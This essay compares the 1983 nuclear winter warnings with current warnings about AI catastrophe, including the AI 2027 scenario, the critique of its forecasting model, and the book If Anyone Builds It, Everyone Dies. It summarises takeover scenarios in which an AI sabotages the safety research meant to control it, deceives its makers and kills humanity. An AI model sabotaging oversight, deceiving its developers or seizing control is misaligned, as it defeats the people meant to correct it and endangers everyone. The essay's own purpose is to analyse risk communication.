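In May 2023 more than 350 technology executives and researchers signed a 22-word public warning that put "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organized the statement, left out specific policies because a long list of them "dilutes the message." Sagan's steering committee had given almost the same reason in 1983. By the next day critics were accusing the industry of fear-mongering, according to Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023).

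Researchers who fear an AI catastrophe have to decide, as Sagan did, how early to speak and how certain to sound. Two publications from 2025 took different approaches, and some results are already available to judge them by.

### Earlier comparisons

Most writers who compare nuclear winter with AI discuss the dangers and ignore how the researchers behaved. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* argues that AI resembles the uncertain chain of failures in a nuclear winter more than a sudden nuclear strike. Its examples are disinformation and political polarization, which are already spreading. It discusses which harms to watch but not how scientists should warn of them.

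Skeptics put both nuclear winter and AI catastrophe on a list of failed prophecies. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places nuclear winter between nuclear war and overpopulation in a series that now ends with AI. Mueller's *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) starts its list with the chemical weapons of the First World War. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, and cites a 1964 announcement that the world had entered an age of famine.

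Lists of failed doomsday forecasts are a good reason to distrust confident dates for the end of the world. They are weaker evidence about AI itself, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Nuclear winter does not belong on a list of refuted forecasts, because no large nuclear war has tested it and the Kuwait fires were too small to do so.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the academic literature, finds that some authors draw lessons from nuclear history about what not to do. It also lists differences that limit the comparison: AI is software, it advances very fast, and private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start.

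### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the near future. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. In the story, a company automates its own research during 2027 and builds a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every mental task. The company finds signs that its AI is sabotaging the research meant to keep it under control. In one ending the company keeps racing against China, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other the company slows down briefly and switches to a safer method, and humanity survives. The writers thought the first ending more likely, according to *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview with one of them.

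The AI Futures Project worked on its scenario, *AI 2027*, for more than a year. *AI 2027* reports that the team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts. The project's *About Us* page puts the number of reviewers in the hundreds and names many of them, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry. The team also offered $100 for each error that readers found and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. No journal refereed the work, and some reviewers saw only parts of it.

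Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story was one of many possible futures, and the one that seemed most likely to the team. But 2027 was only the most likely single year for AI that matches top human experts, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Kokotajlo saw a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028, and Lifland by 2031. These dates are their medians. A forecaster's median is later than the most likely year when the forecaster thinks AGI might take decades, because those late dates delay the median without changing which year is most likely.

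Many of the story's details were much less likely than its overall direction. Lifland recalled putting the chance that an AI would develop the particular goals in the story at perhaps 10 or 20 percent. The exact story cannot be more likely than that, although an AI with other goals might also take over. Kokotajlo had told *The New York Times* in 2024 that he saw a 70 percent chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity by any route.

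### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

The most thorough criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined only the part of the work that forecasts when AI will be able to replace human programmers. One version of that forecast uses the "time horizon," the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with 80 percent success. The research group METR had found this horizon doubling every few months. The AI 2027 team gave roughly 40 percent weight to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

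$$4.5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots) = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45\ \text{months}.$$

On this curve, the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. When one reader changed that value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman programmer was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

The 10 percent matters as much to this curve as the suburban smoke estimate did to TTAPS. With 5 percent, the horizon would take 90 months to become infinite, and with 15 percent only 30. In the original model, the team treated 10 percent as exact, although they had essentially guessed it and titotal found no strong evidence for it. The curve is less absurd than its endpoint suggests, because the team used it only up to the point where AI could do a programmer's job.

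Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, and the team paid titotal $500. He continued to defend this kind of forecasting, and so did *The practical value of flawed models*, which accepts much of the critique. Lifland also admitted that he had hesitated to add a prominent warning that the model relied on intuitive estimates, partly because it might lead people to dismiss a forecast he considered informative. He said this might be motivated reasoning. Sagan left out the ocean correction for a similar reason, to manage how readers would react to a number.

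The first results were mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measured time horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of their 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in a graph they had shared, which contained an error. The agreement with the model is weak evidence for or against the disputed 10 percent assumption, because the first three doublings take about 12 months with it and 13.5 without it, a difference that is hard to detect in a year of data. The gap becomes large only later, and ten doublings take about 29 months with the assumption and 45 without it.

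### Moving the dates in public

By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. Newspapers reported a bigger change. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted the scenario's 2027 date with a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with a new median.

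The complaint is correct, but the team helped cause the confusion. It put the most likely year in the title and, as it conceded, did not display its medians prominently. It added an explanation to the front page only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. Lifland told AXRP that the title had focused attention on that year more than the team expected. Thompson and Schneider's 1986 graph had caused a similar dispute over the ocean correction.

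In February 2026 the team also graded its own predictions and judged that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the story. For example, it had predicted that AI would score 85 percent on a programming test by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5 percent. But OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted.

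A later update, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), raised the estimated pace to between 70 and 90 percent. Part of the increase may come from a change in the test, because the team dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the missed one on programming. The update discloses this change and names other errors. The story had China merging its AI projects into one by mid-2026, which had not happened, and the measure of public attention to AI had not risen as predicted. The team also acknowledges that it may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing numbers. Seitz had accused the TTAPS team of much the same bias, but the statement is more useful coming from the forecasters themselves.

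### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that engineers train modern AI systems without understanding what the systems learn, so a superintelligence would end up with goals that nobody chose. It would pursue those goals using resources that people need to live, and people would be unable to stop it. They think humanity would get only one attempt to build one safely, because nobody could correct a superintelligence that had already won. They illustrate the argument with a story about an AI called Sable, which they present as one of many possible paths.

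The book came from a commercial publisher, which would not normally send a manuscript to scientific referees. Early readers, including Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, supplied praise for the launch. His praise shows that a careful outsider found the argument clear, but an economist cannot vouch for predictions about machine learning. Seitz had complained that Sagan collected favorable quotations in a similar way.

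Yudkowsky and Soares express far more certainty than AI 2027 does. The newsletter Understanding AI describes Soares as believing that superintelligent AI will kill everyone. Their book makes a conditional prediction that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. It sets no date, because Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome is much easier to predict than the timing.

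In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also attach a specific policy to their warning. They want an international treaty to stop the race to superintelligence, and suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. If a country builds a data center that violates the treaty and refuses to stop, they think other countries should be ready to destroy it.

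Reviewers disagreed more about whether catastrophe was certain than about whether there was any danger. In *New Scientist*, Jacob Aron called the arguments superficially appealing but fatally flawed. Clara Collier, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, thought the book's case depended on a sudden jump in AI ability that it did not properly defend. The philosopher William MacAskill, who had reviewed AI 2027 before its release, takes the risk of an AI takeover very seriously but found the arguments for near-certainty weak. If progress is gradual, researchers may be able to learn from the failures of weaker systems before they build stronger ones, which would reduce the danger without removing it.

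### How they compare with 1983

| | Nuclear winter, 1983 | AI 2027 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before publicity | Almost 100 scientists at a closed meeting; journal paper not yet out | Over 100 readers of drafts; no journal | Selected early readers; no formal refereeing |
| Labelling of the worst case | "Nominal" and "severe" cases in the paper; few caveats in *Parade* | "Best guess," with a year in the title earlier than the authors' medians | Near-certain, if anyone builds superintelligence |
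| Tie to one policy | Cuts of over 90 percent, proposed within weeks | None at launch; a detailed plan 15 months later | A worldwide halt, proposed in the book |
| Independent checking | Supporting details unpublished for years | Public code; a long critique in under three months | Anyone can examine the argument, but little of it can be measured |
| Handling of revisions | Milder forecast in 1990, presented as confirmation | Dated forecasts and published grades | No date to revise |

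AI 2027 was easier for outsiders to check than TTAPS. titotal, who had no special access, found its weakest assumption within weeks by reading about 300 lines of code. In 1983 only people who had received the long draft could have done anything similar. In both projects the authors chose the early reviewers, and many of AI 2027's named reviewers work on AI safety. Reviewers may also disagree with the result, so a list of their names is not evidence of agreement. Sagan blurred the distinction between reviewing and agreeing when he wrote in *Parade* of more than 100 scientists.

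The AI Futures Project separated its forecast from its policy more than Sagan did. The website states that *AI 2027* is "not a recommendation or exhortation." The project published its recommendation in July 2026 in *AI 2040*, which describes how governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. Planned Obsolescence calls the plan, at its most basic, an arms control deal between the United States and China. The separation is incomplete, because readers of *AI 2027* could already see that humanity survived in the ending where the company slowed down. Now that the same people publish both forecasts and a plan, critics can ask whether the plan influences the forecasts.

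The book makes no such separation, but its authors, unlike Sagan and the biologists, make clear how likely they think extinction is, so critics know exactly which claim to dispute.

### The case for speed and the case for waiting

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends early warnings about AI with a rule from safety engineering: the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. If preventing a disaster would cost $C$ and the disaster would do harm $H$, ignoring it makes sense only when its probability is below

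$$p = \frac{C}{H}.$$

If a catastrophe would do a million times as much harm as a warning about it, the warning is justified when the chance of catastrophe is greater than one in a million. A researcher who has reason to think the chance is several percent should therefore warn the public before the evidence is complete.

The rule is for deciding when to act, and Sagan used a version of it in *Foreign Affairs*. It does not justify describing a chance of several percent as settled science. It is also harder to apply when the preventive step is itself dangerous. A government that believes superintelligence is two years away might negotiate a halt or decide to race.

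The pace of AI progress strengthens the argument for publishing quickly. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. A forecast that spent a year in peer review would have been out of date when it appeared. In 1983 the physics of smoke was not going to change while *Science* prepared the paper, so Sagan gained only eight weeks by going public early.

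The case for waiting to publicize a scenario is that corrections reach fewer people than the mistakes they correct. Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks, and Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Far fewer people will read a correction to its timelines model. Sagan's concession about the Kuwait oil fires also reached fewer people than his original prediction.

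Television still conveys doubt poorly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) reported similar warnings from the industry that month. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against personal attacks and valued the account of what people inside the companies think. But Marcus, a named reviewer of AI 2027, thought that some of Coxon's claims were speculative or outside Coxon's expertise, and that the media rarely distinguish such claims from informed ones.

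Researchers can avoid both a year of silence and an unreviewed announcement. An AI forecast could go through open review, as Robock's 2007 paper on a small nuclear war did, or be published with invited criticism alongside it.

### Where the analogy fails

AI forecasts, unlike nuclear winter forecasts, include predictions about test results, revenue and computing power that can be checked within months. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of these predictions and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

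The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before.

Todd considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts. He relies partly on the team's own estimate of 70 to 90 percent, which is not an independent check. He also points out that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. AI 2027 therefore overestimated the overall pace of progress but underestimated revenue. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

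Skeptics' predictions can fail just as visibly. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* checks a November 2024 talk in which the writer Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company." Meta's revenue grew 22 percent in 2025 and 30 percent in the first half of 2026.

These scores cover the early part of the argument by showing how fast AI is becoming more capable. The catastrophe in AI 2027 depends on that progress, but it also requires an AI with harmful goals that deceives its makers and then defeats them, which revenue figures can't test. Similarly, evidence from volcanoes and Martian dust confirmed TTAPS's treatment of sunlight but could not show how much smoke a burning city would produce.

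Incidents provide some evidence about the later steps. If a company caught an AI sabotaging safety research, as in the story, the warning would become more credible. But an incident in a weak system may not show what a strong one would do, just as researchers learned little about burning cities from the Kuwait fires. AI researchers need to explain what an incident in a weak system would imply about a stronger one, and they should do so before they know which side the incident favors.

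AI forecasters also have no equivalent of the physics that let researchers at Los Alamos and Rutgers agree on the cooling from a given amount of soot. Researchers who agree about an AI's abilities can still disagree completely about what goals it would have. A confident probability of extinction from AI is therefore harder to justify than a confident estimate of cooling was in 1983.

The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are also harder to score because they assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, without governments slowing it down. The team admits that it had been unclear about this before. The forecasts are now conditional, like forecasts of nuclear winter, so a treaty that delays superintelligence would not prove them wrong. The team can still be wrong about what was technically possible, but outsiders will find that harder to show.

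### Who gains from the warnings

Unlike Sagan, who did not sell nuclear weapons, many people who warn about AI work for companies that build it. Some critics think the warnings serve those companies. *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*, an opinion piece circulating online without an author's name, calls the warnings "as much a sales tactic" as an honest prediction. A product that might destroy the world sounds powerful, and executives asked Congress for regulation while selling to the government. Strict rules could also burden small competitors more than large firms.

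The theory explains some warnings better than others. Talk of extinction also invites lawsuits and restrictions, and the same piece criticizes the executives for now telling everyone to calm down. Daniel Kokotajlo, the main author of AI 2027, does not work for a company that sells AI, and neither do Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and called for more openness from the leading companies. The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, has interests of its own, since it depends on donations and attention. It discloses on its website that its head of operations also helps manage an AI venture fund.

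In the nuclear winter dispute, statements were most informative when they went against the speaker's interests, as when the weapons laboratory at Livermore broadly agreed with TTAPS. A warning from an AI executive is harder to interpret because the executive may gain or lose from it. It is sensible to give such a warning little weight as testimony and to ask for the evidence behind it, which companies often keep private. Readers cannot check secret test results, just as they could not check the 136 pages that TTAPS left unpublished.

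### Does advocacy cost scientists trust?

*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) argues that AI researchers can influence policy because others recognize their expertise and because they have access to decision-makers. Advocacy that destroyed their credibility would defeat its own purpose. Several studies have tested how the public reacts to scientists who take positions, though none described here concerned AI.

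John Kotcher and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six social media posts by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a research finding to support for a specific policy. Participants rated the scientist's credibility about equally high for five of the six posts, including a call to limit carbon dioxide from coal power plants. Ratings dropped only when the scientist called for more nuclear power plants. Which policy a scientist supports therefore seems to matter more than whether the scientist advocates at all, but an experiment with a single post by a fictional scientist cannot show how years of campaigning would affect credibility.

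Taking sides in party politics is riskier. Floyd Zhang's *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023) reports an experiment with 4,260 Americans, some of whom were told that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less, asked for fewer of its articles about vaccines, and lost some trust in scientists generally. Biden supporters' trust barely rose.

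*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues, surveyed 71,922 people and found an average trust in scientists of 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. About 52 percent wanted scientists to be more involved in making policy, and only 23 percent thought scientists should not advocate specific policies. These opinions are about scientists in general, and people may react differently to a scientist who opposes something they want.

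Two other studies bear on Schneider's worry that voicing doubts makes a scientist less effective. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people. Telling people that a figure was uncertain lowered their trust only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of as a numerical range. For *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (2016), Charles Ebersole and colleagues surveyed 4,786 American adults, who judged scientists more by how they responded when others failed to reproduce a result than by whether the result was true.

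All of this concerns the general public, but the harm to Sagan came largely from other scientists. Smithsonian magazine describes a barrage of criticism after the *Parade* article, some of it from scientists who resented him for using his fame for advocacy. The 1992 Academy vote was also a judgment by colleagues. AI researchers who keep the public's trust could still lose the trust of other specialists, whom reporters and officials will ask for a second opinion.

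### What researchers should do

The best-supported practice is to publish the assumptions, data and code on the day of the announcement. Most scientists could not check the TTAPS smoke estimates because details were missing. Open code let one outsider improve the AI 2027 model within months. The main drawback of publishing this material is embarrassment. Some company details could help competitors or criminals, so companies may have to show those to outside evaluators instead.

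The case for putting the caveat wherever the frightening number goes is almost as strong. Most people who heard −25°C never heard about the ocean correction, and many who heard "2027" never learned that the authors' median forecasts were later. An explanation in a footnote or a later blog post did not correct either impression. The experiments on uncertainty suggest that giving a range reduces trust only slightly, so a headline could give both the median and the most likely year. Researchers who present a worst case should say how likely they think it is, even if the figure is rough. They should also report how many specialists agree with the conclusion, separately from how many read the draft.

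Researchers should report revisions using the same measure as the original forecast, and keep scoring their old predictions when they add new ones. The survey on reputations supports admitting errors openly, and the AI Futures Project has done so without obvious loss of influence. But the evidence is only moderate, since the press still misreported the change in the project's forecast and nobody has measured how the revisions affected trust in the project.

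The evidence for keeping quiet about policy is weak. Kotcher's experiment suggests that scientists can often make recommendations without losing credibility, though Zhang's is a good reason to avoid endorsing candidates. Publishing the forecast separately from the recommendation is still worthwhile, because readers who reject a treaty can then use the forecast. It also lets critics see whether the forecast changes when the recommended policy does.

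Little evidence supports requiring researchers to wait for journal publication before they publicize a scenario. In 1983, peer review did not settle how much smoke a nuclear war would produce, and the most useful review of AI 2027 came after its release. Researchers should instead pay a few capable skeptics to criticize the work before its launch, and publish their critiques alongside it. Nobody has tested whether this would make an AI warning more accurate or more persuasive, but it would have cost Sagan's sponsors much less than the $100,000 they spent on publicity.
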